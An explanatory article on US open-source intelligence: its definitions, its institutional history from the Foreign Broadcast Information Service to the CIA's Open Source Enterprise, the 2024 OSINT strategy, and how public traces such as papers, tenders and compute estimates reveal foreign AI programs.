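# Open-source intelligence and what public information reveals about foreign AI programs

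## What open-source intelligence is and what it is asked to find out

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence drawn only from information anyone may lawfully see or buy, such as journals, broadcasts, websites, official notices, company databases and commercial satellite images. Government agencies, companies, research institutes and amateurs all produce it. Other intelligence disciplines include running human agents and intercepting communications. Unlike those two, OSINT relies on raw material that an outsider can, in principle, look up.

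Analysts use open-source intelligence, among other things, to find out what other countries can research, build and deploy. Artificial intelligence is difficult to assess this way because private companies do much of the work and publish only some of it. American analysts are most interested in China's AI program.

*Members of the IC*, by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists 18 organizations in the US intelligence community (IC): two independent agencies, nine parts of the Department of Defense and seven offices in other departments. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates them through ODNI, which was created in the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001 (Banco, 2026, *US intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director*). The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as DNI in July 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's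 next intelligence director*), and in October he also took on the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). One official therefore now oversees both intelligence on foreign AI and much of the policy that draws on it. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) supplies intelligence to senior policymakers. Its director is also the functional manager for OSINT, who sets standards for open-source work across the IC, and the head of the CIA's Open Source Enterprise handles that job from day to day. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign militaries and leads open-source work inside the Department of Defense.

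### The official definition

*The INT of First Resort*, an ODNI strategy for 2024 to 2026, aims to coordinate how agencies buy and collect data, build tools and train staff. ("INT" is shorthand for an intelligence discipline.) It gives the current official definition of OSINT, which is "intelligence derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that addresses "specific intelligence priorities ...". DIA's *OSINT*, a short public introduction, defines it in almost the same words.

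"Exclusively" is the strictest word in the definition. An analyst who estimates the size of a Chinese data center from construction tenders and purchased images has produced OSINT. If the analyst adds one intercepted phone call, the result is all-source analysis, which combines secret and open information. The Department of Defense's *OSINT Strategy 2024–2028* (2023) accordingly treats OSINT as a collection discipline, whose reports feed all-source analysis and help other collectors decide where to look. The strict definition is useful because a report with no secret material is much easier to share, and ODNI says OSINT suits new kinds of partnership because the material is unclassified.

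The definition is hard to apply when a secret source tells an analyst which obscure provincial tender to read, and the analyst then writes a report that cites only the tender. Every cited fact is public, but the analyst's reason for thinking the tender matters is secret. The definition concerns what intelligence is derived from, so the report arguably doesn't count as open-source, though nobody could tell from reading it.

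ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) defines the two permitted kinds of information. Publicly available information (PAI) is anything published or broadcast for the public, anything the public can reach online, request or buy, and anything a casual observer could see or hear, for instance at an open meeting. Commercially available information (CAI) is information of a type customarily sold, leased or licensed to the general public or to other non-governmental buyers. The categories overlap because PAI includes material available "by subscription or purchase". A subscription database of Chinese company records, for example, is plausibly both.

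CAI also includes data that a company knowingly and voluntarily supplies for the government's exclusive use, so some reporting that officially counts as open-source may rest on material that no outsider can buy or check.

The last part of the definition separates OSINT from a collection of public material. Roughly, a priority is a subject that leaders have ranked as important, a requirement is a question that someone has formally asked, and a gap is something analysts know they do not know. A thousand downloaded papers on machine learning are PAI, and they contribute to OSINT once an analyst uses them to answer a question such as whether a particular laboratory can train a large model without foreign chips. Federal News Network reported that when ODNI set rules in December 2024 for how agencies cite open material, it named PAI, CAI and OSINT separately.

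The definition that U.S. House members wrote into their intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2026 omits this last clause. It keeps "exclusively" but ends after the two kinds of information. The final law left out the bill's reforms to open-source work, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Under the shorter definition, only the word "intelligence" would indicate whether gathering public data with no particular question in mind counts as OSINT. That matters for counting staff, because the House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would require the DNI to tell Congress how many people have OSINT duties.

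Purpose also separates intelligence from journalism. Ashdown (2022), in *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence*, defines intelligence as sensemaking that supports a decision maker. A reporter and an agency analyst may study the same images and write nearly the same text, but the reporter writes to inform the public, while the analyst writes for someone who has to act. By this definition, much of what people post online as "OSINT" is journalism, scholarship or marketing. Bellingcat, an investigative group that outsiders often associate with the term, does not use it for its own work.

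The test is a little awkward to apply, since the finished product doesn't show intent and a think tank may write a study of Chinese laboratories for both officials and newspaper readers. It also has no bearing on whether an inference, such as one drawn from a hiring record, is sound. The work of journalists and academics is therefore evidence about foreign AI programs whether or not it counts as intelligence.

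Open-source intelligence (OSINT) shares only a name with open-source software, which has a license that lets anyone read, change and share its code. The term is even more confusing in AI, because people often call a model "open source" when its developer has posted only the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The training data and code may remain private. "Open-weight" is the more exact term for a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An analyst who downloads a Chinese open-weight model and tests it to answer an official's question is doing OSINT, whatever the model's license.

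### A journal article, a satellite image and a leak

A journal article is clearly PAI, even behind a paywall, and ODNI exempts journal articles, books and newspapers from the extra controls on sensitive purchased data. The article alone is only information, but an analyst can use it to produce OSINT, for example by comparing its authors' affiliations with those on earlier papers and finding that a military university has joined a project the agency was asked about.

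A purchased satellite image is commercially available information, so a report that relies on it fits the definition of open-source intelligence. But the intelligence community has a separate discipline for imagery and mapping, geospatial intelligence, which the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency manages. ODNI lists both disciplines in a footnote to the strategy but gives no rule for material that could fall under both, so the same picture of a half-built data center could count as either. The distinction hardly matters to someone trying to learn about the data center, though it will matter to agencies dividing up budgets.

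A more serious difficulty is that images officially for sale to anyone can be hard to get or use in practice. Google Earth is open to anyone with an internet connection, but Ashdown points out that recent or frequent images can be too expensive for outsiders, and that radar images take special skill to read. The provider may also restrict which images it releases, or other customers may be competing for the satellite's time.

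People disagree about whether leaked documents count as open-source material. If an employee of a Chinese laboratory copies an internal training plan and posts it on a public forum, the plan qualifies as publicly available information on a plain reading of ODNI's definition, which covers whatever is "accessible online or otherwise to the public" and sets no condition on how it got there. If the employee had instead given the plan to a CIA officer, it would have been human intelligence, and ODNI expressly excludes material from human sources from its definition of commercially available information.

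It is less clear whether stolen data counts as open source when it is sold for a nominal fee on social media platforms and the dark web. Some civil society organizations treat it as open source while others forbid their staff to use it, and Ashdown thinks neither position is straightforwardly correct. If publicly available information means only what anyone may lawfully obtain, the answer could depend on the country where the analyst works. Analysts would probably do better to focus on where the data came from. ODNI requires agencies to make reasonable efforts to trace commercial data to its original source, and the same practice would help with leaks, which can be forged.

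### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To build one, a developer needs specialized chips, often tens of thousands, in data centers that require land, cooling and a lot of electricity. It also needs data, mainly text, code and images, which it gathers from the web, licenses from publishers or generates with other models. Researchers and engineers write the training software and run small experiments to choose the design. During training, the software adjusts the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. Further training rewards it for following instructions and solving problems. The developer then tests the model and decides whether to release it, as a download or a paid service, or keep it in-house.

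Almost all of this work involves people outside the laboratory, so much of it may leave a public trace. A state-backed buyer of chips may have to publish a tender, and a builder may need a permit. Programs that gather web pages leave entries in the logs of the sites they visit. Companies advertise jobs, and the people they hire update their career pages. Researchers publish to win credit and attract colleagues. Developers announce test scores to win customers, and anyone can examine a model once its parameters are online. Training leaves the fewest public traces because it happens indoors on machines the developer controls. A satellite image may show the cooling equipment on the roof, but not what the chips compute.

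Traces can sometimes check one another, and training compute is a good example. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For standard designs a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of text fragments, or tokens, that the model processes in training. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction, and about four more to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

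An outsider can also estimate the same quantity from the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second and running at 40 percent of that rate, together perform $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second and would finish the job in about 17 days. If the laboratory had only 500 such chips, the run would have taken nearly a year, and an analyst would have reason to doubt either the paper or the chip count. Both calculations cover a single training run and leave out failed runs and preliminary experiments, which can use more computing than the run a laboratory reports.

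A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A high score is fair evidence of what a model can do on similar tasks, but weaker evidence about the organization that built it. One reason is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A laboratory that distills a foreign rival's model may come close to its scores without the chips or methods it would have needed to reach them alone, and it could fall behind again if the rival cut off access.

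An analyst wants to know the state of a whole program: its best internal model, computing capacity, skilled people, government and military uses, and plans. Public evidence covers these unevenly. A job advertisement shows that a company wants to hire, possibly months or years before any result. Developers choose which models to release for download, and may already be running better ones internally. The analyst has to work out which of this evidence indicates how far a foreign program has come.

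## The DNI Open Source Center and its move into the CIA

For more than eighty years, US analysts have got much of their foreign public material from a single organization, which has had several names and four parent agencies. It began in 1941 as a radio monitoring service, became the DNI Open Source Center in 2005, and has been the CIA's Open Source Enterprise since 2015. Because the CIA has run it since 1947, the changes of 2005 and 2015 affected who directed the staff and how much standing they had more than where they worked.

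### The Foreign Broadcast Information Service

Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945* traces the idea of monitoring foreign broadcasts to Breckinridge Long, an assistant secretary of state who worried that the war would close American embassies and cut off their reports. Long turned to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated domestic radio, and on 26 February 1941 the FCC received money for a Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service. Its staff recorded and translated foreign broadcasts, and from that November they published a daily report for government readers.

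The first analytic report came out on 6 December 1941. The analysts compared the past week's Japanese broadcasts with those from earlier periods of tension in the Pacific and noticed that Radio Tokyo had stopped appealing for peace. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The report gave no date or target, so calling it a warning of the attack would be an exaggeration. But the method was sound, because a change in what a government tells the world can be informative even when all of it is propaganda.

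Broadcasts occasionally carried technical facts too. On 31 May 1945, a Japanese station in Singapore explained how the balloon bombs Japan had been sending across the Pacific worked. A barometric device dropped a sandbag each time the balloon sank to a certain altitude and released the bombs when the sandbags ran out, after 80 to 120 hours of flight.

The service found it hard to hire people who could understand what they heard. In late 1942 it sent Mary Mueller to look for translators in the internment camps where the government was holding Japanese Americans. According to her records, she interviewed 174 people, tested 100 and judged 22 well qualified. Five of the best accepted jobs, and another agency took at least one of them before he could start. Mueller complained that an Army recruiter, who had visited the same camps about six weeks earlier, had left very few good candidates.

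The FCC renamed the service the Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service in July 1942. The National Archives' *Records of the Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service* dates the change to July 28, while CIA's *Foreign Broadcast Information Service History, Part 1* (1969) dates it to July 26. According to the short history *Foreign Broadcast Information Service*, the FCC planned to close the service after the war. The War Department took it over at the end of 1945 and transferred it in August 1946 to the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor. It became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS) that autumn and joined the CIA when the agency opened in 1947.

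During the Cold War, FBIS grew to nearly 20 listening posts and translated foreign newspapers and magazines as well as broadcasts. Intelligence officers also read Soviet scientific journals. In *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence*, Pulju (2024) reviews what the CIA's own journal had published about open sources. Two writers, in 1958 and 1963, wrote that open sources supplied most of the intelligence on Soviet military doctrine, weapons programs, and research and development. Satellite photography later reduced that dependence, but Herman Croom wrote in 1969 that open sources often gave the first indication of research with military significance.

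Croom's observation is probably the closest precedent for reading Chinese AI papers today, although it is a practitioner's judgment and not a measurement. The skill could be very specific. When China abolished military insignia during the Cultural Revolution, for example, analysts learned to identify officers by counting the pockets on their uniforms.

### The proposals for a center

In the 1990s computer networks greatly increased the supply of public material, and people disagreed about whether the government should collect it at all. *The Intelligence Community*, a 1993 paper from the Clinton administration's National Performance Review, recorded the view that agencies with tight budgets could not afford to gather what private firms were already gathering. A year earlier, the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, had taken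 the opposite course by setting up a Community Open Source Program Office to coordinate the work.

Congress created the Aspin-Brown Commission to review intelligence after the Cold War. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, a chapter of their 1996 report, the commissioners noted that the CIA's open-source material had grown tenfold in four years. They cited an estimate that open sources supplied as much as 95 percent of the information in some fields, such as economic analysis. Yet analysts had only limited access to open-source databases, and the commissioners called the effort to make them available "inexplicably slow".

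People have quoted such percentages for decades, usually to argue that open sources deserve more money. These figures measure the volume of information, so readers can't tell from them whether the other 5 percent contained the fact that settled the question.

The commissioners also ran an impromptu test. They picked a subject of current national security interest, collected what they could from open sources alone, and compared it with what the intelligence agencies could supply. The open material was substantial and on some points more detailed, but it took longer to produce, needed checking, and left out many aspects that mattered to policymakers. Although this was one trial on one subject, it showed where open sources fell short. The commission recommended a computer network connecting analysts to public material, to be treated as a top funding priority, and did not ask for a new organization.

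In 2004, the 9/11 Commission's final report included a chart of a reorganized intelligence community that showed an open-source agency within the CIA. According to *Open Source Intelligence (OSINT)*, a 2008 Congressional Research Service report, the commissioners did not elaborate on the idea and reportedly lacked the time to explore it. The chart is therefore weak support for any particular design, including the separate agency that some people still want.

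In section 1052 of the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, Congress said the DNI should establish a center to coordinate the collection, analysis, production and distribution of open-source intelligence. This was a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force. The section did require the DNI to ensure that agencies made "efficient and effective use" of open-source information and analysis. It also required him to tell the intelligence committees by 30 June 2005 whether he would create a center and, if not, how agencies would use open sources without one.

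The WMD Commission, appointed by President George W. Bush to examine intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, reported in 2005, before that deadline. It recommended creating an Open Source Directorate in the CIA that would use the internet and modern software to get public material to analysts. The commissioners thought the directorate should at least store many or most of the world's online newspapers and periodicals every day, in any language, since most stayed online only briefly. They argued that agencies would never use open sources effectively without an institutional home and a champion for them. They hoped the use of open sources would eventually become so widespread that a separate directorate would be unnecessary.

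The White House responded on 29 June in *Bush Administration Actions To Implement WMD Commission Recommendations* (2005). It agreed that analysts needed better access to open-source information, but put ODNI rather than the CIA in charge of a program for the whole intelligence community. A new assistant deputy director would manage the program and argue for open-source collection.

A month later, according to the Congressional Research Service, Michael Hayden, then the DNI's deputy, told a House subcommittee that he pictured "a kind of a SWAT team of experts" who would go into an agency, explain what open sources could contribute and set up the work. The center that opened in November was much bigger than such a team might have needed to be, because it took over FBIS and its translators.

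### Two lines of authority

DNI John Negroponte and CIA director Porter Goss announced the DNI Open Source Center on 8 November 2005. CIA's *Establishment of the DNI Open Source Center* (2005) gives 1 November as the effective date and lists the center's functions as collection, analysis and research, training, and information technology management. ODNI (2005) listed the center's source material as the internet, databases, press, radio, television, video, geospatial data, photographs and commercial imagery. Negroponte called the center the centerpiece of his response to the WMD Commission.

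Douglas Naquin, who had been running FBIS, became the director. One of his two deputies managed daily operations and the other handled relations with the rest of the intelligence community. Naquin reported to the CIA's deputy director but carried out strategy and policy that came from the DNI.

Eliot Jardines set that policy. ODNI's *Senior Leadership Positions Announced* (2005) named him Assistant Deputy Director of National Intelligence for Open Source on 7 December and gave him responsibility for strategic direction, policy and funding. He was an outsider who had founded a company that sold open-source intelligence to public and private clients. Secrecy News' *Open Source Intelligence Director Named* (2005) quotes him as wanting OSINT to be "an equal partner" with human and signals intelligence.

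Intelligence Community Directive 301, ODNI's *National Open Source Enterprise* (2006), formalized the division of labor on 11 July 2006. One office would set strategy and many agencies would carry it out. "Enterprise" here meant the open-source work of the whole community, though the CIA later used the word for the center alone. Jardines's office could give tasks to any intelligence agency's open-source units, and it oversaw their purchases of tools and services. Before acquiring a major new tool, an agency had to check with his office for duplication. Afterwards it had to share the tool and whatever it collected, unless a law, a DNI directive or a contract forbade this. Jardines also chaired a National Open Source Committee of senior officials from the main agencies.

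The CIA director ran the center on the DNI's behalf as "executive agent". The CIA chose the center's director with ODNI's agreement, and at least one deputy had to come from another agency.

Directive 301 also protected the center's money, which was a separate item in the CIA's budget. Nobody could "tax" it (take a share for other purposes) or move it elsewhere without the DNI's approval. The precaution was reasonable, since the Director of Central Intelligence had reportedly remarked in 2005 that he only had money to pay for secrets.

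Directive 301 defined open-source information as publicly available information that anyone can lawfully obtain "by request, purchase, or observation". Purchased data therefore counted as public, without the separate category of commercially available information that agencies use today. The directive's preferred term was "acquisition" rather than "collection", on the reasoning that someone else had already collected the material and analysts were getting it second-hand. That is true of a newspaper or journal, but it fits less well when an agency commissions new satellite images from a company.

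The arrangement had an obvious weakness in that it depended on the DNI being willing to use his authority over a unit inside another agency. Jardines could set the center's strategy, but Naquin answered to the CIA every day, and CIA managers carried out the budget.

### What the center did

By early 2008 the center had several hundred full-time staff, some on loan to other agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The staff translated and transcribed foreign media, downloaded hundreds of newspapers and journals a day, answered research requests from other agencies and taught analysts how to search. They also tried to create a professional "guild" of open-source specialists with common standards.

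OODA Loop's *Eliot, making waves* describes how the center increased its work on bloggers around the world and how Naquin's staff were developing ways to judge the reliability of their blogs. Free Government Information's *The CIA now has its own bloggers* repeats Naquin's remark to the *Washington Post* that an open source was "anything that can be legally obtained".

Other agencies did respond. In March 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, gave an internal team 30 days to recommend how to make better use of public information. Quirk (2006), in *Taking Full Advantage of Open-Source Information*, a note in the agency's internal newsletter SIDtoday that later leaked, cites the new center as a reason. Six months later another SIDtoday article, *OpenSource.gov* (2006), introduced NSA employees to a website that gathered think-tank studies, professional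 journals and research written for Congress. ODNI also held an open-source conference in July 2007. In the transcript, Jardines (2007), *Remarks and Q&A by the Assistant Deputy Director of National Intelligence*, a colleague introduces it as the first public conference the intelligence community had ever sponsored.

It is much harder to tell whether any of this improved intelligence. Managers measured use by counting how often open-source analyses appeared in the President's Daily Brief, the summary that agencies prepare for the president each day, and by monitoring visits to the website. An analyst who has read both a translated article and a secret report can rarely say how much each contributed to a conclusion, and the Congressional Research Service found no widely accepted way to measure this.

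Progress was also uneven. Military open-source units still worked largely in isolation from the center and from one another, and the Department of Homeland Security was only getting started. Some analysts could not reach the internet from their own desks. Others trusted secret material more because they assumed someone had already vetted it, and managers often encouraged this by giving secret material priority. The report suggested that resistance might be stronger among people who had started work during the Cold War, in which case it would ease with time. But similar complaints were still common in 2024.

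### What changed between 2010 and 2015

The center lost its charter, Directive 301, before it was renamed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)* quotes an ODNI spokesman as confirming that the office rescinded the directive in 2012. ODNI's reason was that a general directive on functional managers already gave the CIA director enough authority over open-source work.

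Directive 301 gave a DNI official detailed powers over open-source work and protected the center's budget from the rest of the CIA. The spokesman mentioned authorities and responsibilities but didn't mention money. Unless an unpublished rule replaced the budget protection, the center lost it three years before the reorganization, even if the change was only meant to tidy up, as it appears.

The public lost access next. FBIS had published translations for decades, and the center at first continued to do so, with restrictions. A librarian at Free Government Information found that the center's website was open only to government employees, contractors and certain foreign partners. Libraries could subscribe to a commercial service, World News Connection, which carried many of the translations but left out anything marked for official use only. At the end of 2013, the CIA stopped supplying its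 translations and analyses to the public.

A CIA spokesman, Ryan Trapani, told FAS that updating the feed cost too much and that a great deal of open-source information was now on the internet. The second reason is fair for English-language news but weak for translations, because most American researchers can't read a Chinese newspaper article even if they can open it. It also doesn't apply to the center's own analyses, which had never been on the open internet. FAS made a similar point about the analyses. Copyright may also have been a problem, since foreign publishers owned much of the material. In 2015 Trapani said that the CIA had no plans to resume regular releases.

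On 1 October 2015, as part of CIA director John Brennan's reorganization of the agency, the DNI Open Source Center became the Open Source Enterprise and joined a new Directorate of Digital Innovation. According to Trapani, the name reflected "the broad relevance and scope of the open source mission". The organization remained the community's center of excellence for open-source collection, analysis and methods, and Brennan stayed on as functional manager.

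At a CIA roundtable in June 2024, Jason Barrett, the intelligence community's OSINT executive, called 2010 to 2020 a "lost decade" for OSINT budgets. According to Pulju, Barrett attributed this to fewer agencies associating their activities with OSINT, while commercial information was growing quickly in volume and value. Randy Nixon, then director of the Open Source Enterprise, added that OSINT budgets had been falling.

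Both men conceded that agencies may spend money on open sources under other headings, such as publications or data procurement. If an agency records the purchase of a shipping database as data procurement, OSINT budgets look smaller while the use of open sources grows. Barrett and Nixon also had an interest in larger budgets. Their account still deserves serious consideration, because they could see figures that the government does not publish, and because the OSINT manager cannot direct money budgeted under another heading.

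### Demotion or modernization?

Brennan's supporters could reasonably defend the new directorate. Far more public information was digital by 2015 than in 2005, and the hard part was often sorting and translating the huge volume of it, which required engineers as much as linguists. DIA reached a similar conclusion about its own open-source unit. Its director, Brad Ahlskog, told the 2024 roundtable that the agency had put the unit with technical collectors because the officers' skills fitted better there than among analysts, and because the separation helped to limit analytic bias. The Open Source Enterprise later built OSIRIS, a generative AI tool that draws findings from open material and was first ready for use in 2023. It might have built a similar tool wherever it was placed, though working among programmers presumably did not hinder it.

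But the digital rationale covers only part of the work. Nixon complained at the same meeting that people equated OSINT with social media or digital data. He said that much of the most useful public information was still in print and on the air, and that collecting and processing it took large resources. He suspected that colleagues took this information for granted because FBIS and its successors had supplied it free since 1941.

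The evidence for a demotion is mainly about rank. In 2006 the head of the center reported to the CIA's deputy director and carried out policy from the DNI. After 2015 the organization was one part of a directorate with a broader mission, and its name no longer mentioned the DNI. In 2024 Emily Harding, a former Senate intelligence staffer now at a Washington think tank, proposed making the Open Source Enterprise a directorate, with a chief who would report to the CIA director and rank equally with the chiefs of operations and analysis. Her proposal implies that the chief did not already have that standing. One participant said that open-source officers were treated as "second-class citizens" and that colleagues dismissed their work as clipping newspapers, but such attitudes are much older than 2015 and can't be blamed on the reorganization.

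The timing also makes it hard to blame the reorganization for the rest of the decline. Barrett's lost decade was half over when the reorganization happened. ODNI had rescinded Directive 301 three years earlier, and the public had lost access to the translations nearly two years earlier. Yearly budget figures would show whether the move made the decline worse, but the government has not released them.

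It is fairer to judge the center by the WMD Commission's plan than by its DNI label. The commissioners had always wanted open-source work inside the CIA, so placing the center there was consistent with the reform. But they had also asked for a separate open-source directorate, which they expected to become unnecessary only once open sources were a routine part of all intelligence work. In 2024, every participant in the roundtable agreed that agencies were still underusing OSINT. The speakers also thought the CIA director had too many other responsibilities to champion it.

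By that standard the 2015 move was a demotion, even if Brennan intended it as modernization. The loss of Directive 301 was probably the more serious setback. The CIA director remained in charge of open-source work under the new name and directorate, but without the directive, open-source managers had no published guarantee that the CIA would not spend their budget on something else. Harding's proposal would restore the rank that the WMD Commission had recommended in 2005, but she put less weight on formal control of budgets. Sam Gordy, an executive at the private intelligence company Janes, disagreed with her on budgets, arguing that an OSINT leader needs the authority to move money.

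## The 2024 open-source strategy and its results

ODNI and the CIA released *The INT of First Resort*, a plan to improve open-source work, on 8 March 2024, according to CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024). Its main text is six pages long and covers 2024 to 2026. Avril Haines, then DNI, described it as the beginning of a long-term process. Three months after its release, Barrett and Nixon, who were from the same two organizations, complained about OSINT budgets at the CIA roundtable.

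The strategy aims to coordinate data purchases, manage collection jointly, adopt new tools, and train staff to common standards. ODNI also promised yearly reviews and a separate action plan with milestones and metrics, but did not promise to publish any of them. The public text has no budget or deadlines, so outsiders can judge the strategy's design more easily than its execution.

### Buying data once

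Agencies buy much of their commercial data separately, so two may pay for the same company database while an analyst at a third doesn't know that either has it. ODNI wanted staff anywhere in the intelligence community to be able to find what other agencies had bought, subject to security rules. Agencies would still do the purchasing, but senior open-source officials would coordinate it with the community's data officers and list public and commercial data in one central catalog. Common tags would let different agencies' systems read the same data. Managers would regularly review how much people used each purchase and what it contributed.

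With such a catalog, someone studying Chinese data centers could learn that another agency already had the right satellite images. Getting the images could still be difficult, because a vendor may charge per user or forbid a buyer to share the data. ODNI didn't explain who would pay for wider licenses or estimate how much agencies were spending on duplicates. Usage figures could also mislead the managers who review them, because a database of Chinese provincial tenders with three regular readers might contain the only evidence of a new computing site.

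Section 511 of the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) proposed a blunter rule for military agencies. It would bar a defense intelligence agency from buying commercial data until the agency's head had determined that no other defense intelligence agency could already supply it. The Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence could allow exceptions, including purchases meant to check the quality of other data. The exception for quality checks is sensible, because an independent second set of images can reveal errors that a copy of the first would repeat.

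Purchased data also raises a privacy problem, since data brokers sell personal information about Americans to intelligence agencies, among other buyers. Some lawmakers and privacy advocates say this lets agencies get around the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. ODNI made its 2024 framework for commercially available information part of the strategy. The framework puts extra controls on sensitive data, but agencies don't need a warrant to buy or search a dataset, as Defense One's *Industry groups push to keep open-source measures in annual intelligence bill* (2025) notes. Civil liberties groups have long wanted a warrant requirement.

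The privacy rules also affect research on foreign AI. A commercial database of AI researchers' careers will include many people who have worked in the United States, some of them citizens or permanent residents. If an agency had to delete every record about an American, it could lose the records that show engineers moving from a California company to a Beijing one.

### Deciding who collects what

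The second goal is meant to keep agencies from repeating one another's open-source searches or using their most sensitive methods to obtain information they could have found in public records. ODNI proposed to start with a list of what every agency already collected from open sources. Officials would compare the list with the government's intelligence priorities and decide which agency was best placed to fill each important gap. A new community-wide computer system would then show participants the outstanding questions and who was working on them.

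ODNI did not require collectors to try open sources first, though the strategy's title suggests that order. Under such an order, if policymakers asked how many advanced chips a Chinese company had installed, open-source officers might first search tenders, customs data and satellite images, and the NSA would intercept communications only to settle what remained unclear. ODNI relied on coordination through "existing OSINT governing bodies" and didn't say who would assign a task if two agencies both wanted it or neither did.

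One can reasonably object to a strict rule, because a public search takes time and sometimes finds nothing, and an urgent question may justify using public and secret sources at once. But without any rule, an agency that prefers its own secret sources has little reason to try public ones first.

### New tools and the risk of AI errors

The third goal addresses the growth of public material beyond what people can read. ODNI wanted agencies to make more use of AI and language technology, and to develop tools with companies and universities. It thought testing these tools on unclassified systems presented "fewer risks and barriers" than testing them on classified networks. It called speed of innovation a critical measure of success, and the section gives no other measure. Speed is a poor measure by itself, because a tool developed quickly can still give wrong answers.

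OSIRIS, the Open Source Enterprise's generative AI tool, is the best-known example of what ODNI had in mind. It predates the strategy, though wider use of it could be a result. ODNI expected generative AI to help analysts find common themes and quickly summarize large amounts of text. It also warned of inaccuracies and "hallucinations", which are invented statements presented as fact.

Small errors may be more dangerous than obvious inventions because the results might still look plausible. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands instead of thousands, and translators sometimes get them wrong by a factor of ten. If a tool made that mistake with the number of tokens in a training run, an analyst who used the $6ND$ approximation would get the training compute wrong by the same factor. A summary could also drop a qualification and turn a company's plan to install 10,000 chips into a statement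 that it had installed them.

Open-source analysts have some protection because they can read the original article. But they can't do so for every item when the tool's main use is to cover more material than they have time to read. A workable compromise might be to check every figure and quotation that supports a conclusion and sample the rest. ODNI said that training and tradecraft must adapt to these risks, but it set no acceptable error rate and described no test that a tool must pass.

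Senators have since taken up one part of the problem. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the bill would direct the intelligence community's chief AI officer to review how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or modified. A label shows readers which passages need checking, although it doesn't make a summary correct. However, Federal News Network reported in July 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was doing the chief AI officer's job.

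### Staff and tradecraft

The fourth goal concerns people and their methods. ODNI wanted common standards for tradecraft (the techniques analysts use to find, check and report information) and a training path from beginner to expert. The training had to suit both full-time open-source officers and all-source analysts who do some open-source work. ODNI wanted staff to be comfortable with data and technology, but said the discipline would still need officers who knew a subject, a language and a culture well.

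That last requirement is especially important in work on China. A good engineer can write a program that downloads every tender from a provincial website, but someone has to recognize that a bland company name belongs to a military supplier. ODNI didn't set a target for the number of such officers or say how many it already had.

Part of the difficulty may be deciding whom to count. An all-source analyst who spends two days a week reading Chinese technical journals is doing open-source work, whatever the job title. If agencies count such people differently, one with a small official OSINT staff may do more of this work than one with a large staff.

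### Governance and the defense strategy

The strategy left four officials sharing responsibility for open-source intelligence: the CIA director, the head of the Open Source Enterprise, an OSINT executive at ODNI, and a manager at DIA who represented the defense agencies. The ODNI executive helped write policy, defined what each agency should do, and tried to keep the intelligence community and the Department of Defense aligned. ODNI described the arrangement as "federated", with all 18 organizations taking part.

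A footnote to the strategy shows how much the system depends on the DNI. An executive order, which only a president can change, names the functional managers for human, geospatial and signals intelligence, but the DNI appointed the one for OSINT under a general power to create such posts. The CIA director is the functional manager for both OSINT and human intelligence.

None of the four officials had clear control of the money. The CIA, DIA and ODNI were to "coordinate resource requests". This was weaker than the 2006 directive that protected the old center's budget. An agency that disliked the plan could presumably attend the meetings without changing its spending.

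The Department of Defense has its own OSINT strategy, which covers 2024 to 2028 and runs two years longer than ODNI's. The two documents overlap a great deal because both cover the department's intelligence agencies. The main difference in emphasis is that the defense strategy treats OSINT as a collection discipline, while ODNI's gave equal weight to collection and to OSINT as a finished product that could inform policymakers directly and reach the wider government.

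The difference could affect work on foreign AI. A military command may want a quick report on a drone unit so it can point a satellite at the right airfield. A study of whether a Chinese laboratory can train large models on domestic chips takes longer, and its readers may be trade officials. Both count as OSINT and need people who read Chinese.

The division of labor inside the Pentagon was still a concern in 2026. A draft amendment on the House Rules Committee website would require the department to maintain guidance on who assigns open-source tasks and how units avoid interfering with one another's work. It would also require officials to identify the roles of DIA, the military departments and the regional commands. The word "maintain" suggests some of this guidance may already exist.

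### Title VI and its opponents

House members tried to put part of the reform into law in 2025. The House Intelligence Committee formed a subcommittee on open-source intelligence (OSINT) that year, and its fiscal 2026 bill was the first such bill to include a title on OSINT. Five of the 11 sections in that title, Title VI, concerned purchasing and budgets. They provided for oversight of data purchases, OSINT budget materials, audits of spending, and quarterly briefings on what agencies were buying. Other sections dealt with standard training, updated directives, and the deletion of data agencies had incidentally collected about Americans.

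Title VI would also have required agencies to appoint senior officials to manage their open-source work. According to Breaking Defense's *House Intel Committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys*, the bill directed the DNI to assign a single official to oversee purchases of commercial data across the intelligence community. These legal requirements would have been a considerable change from ODNI's strategy, which had relied on agencies to coordinate voluntarily.

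Defense One reported that companies such as Babel Street and Graphika, which sell analysis of public and commercial data, signed letters supporting the measures. So did former officials, including Kristin Wood, once a deputy director of the Open Source Center. The OSINT Foundation, a professional association for open-source practitioners in the intelligence community, also supported the measures. One letter argued that within the past two years AI had made it possible for the first time to use unclassified data at scale.

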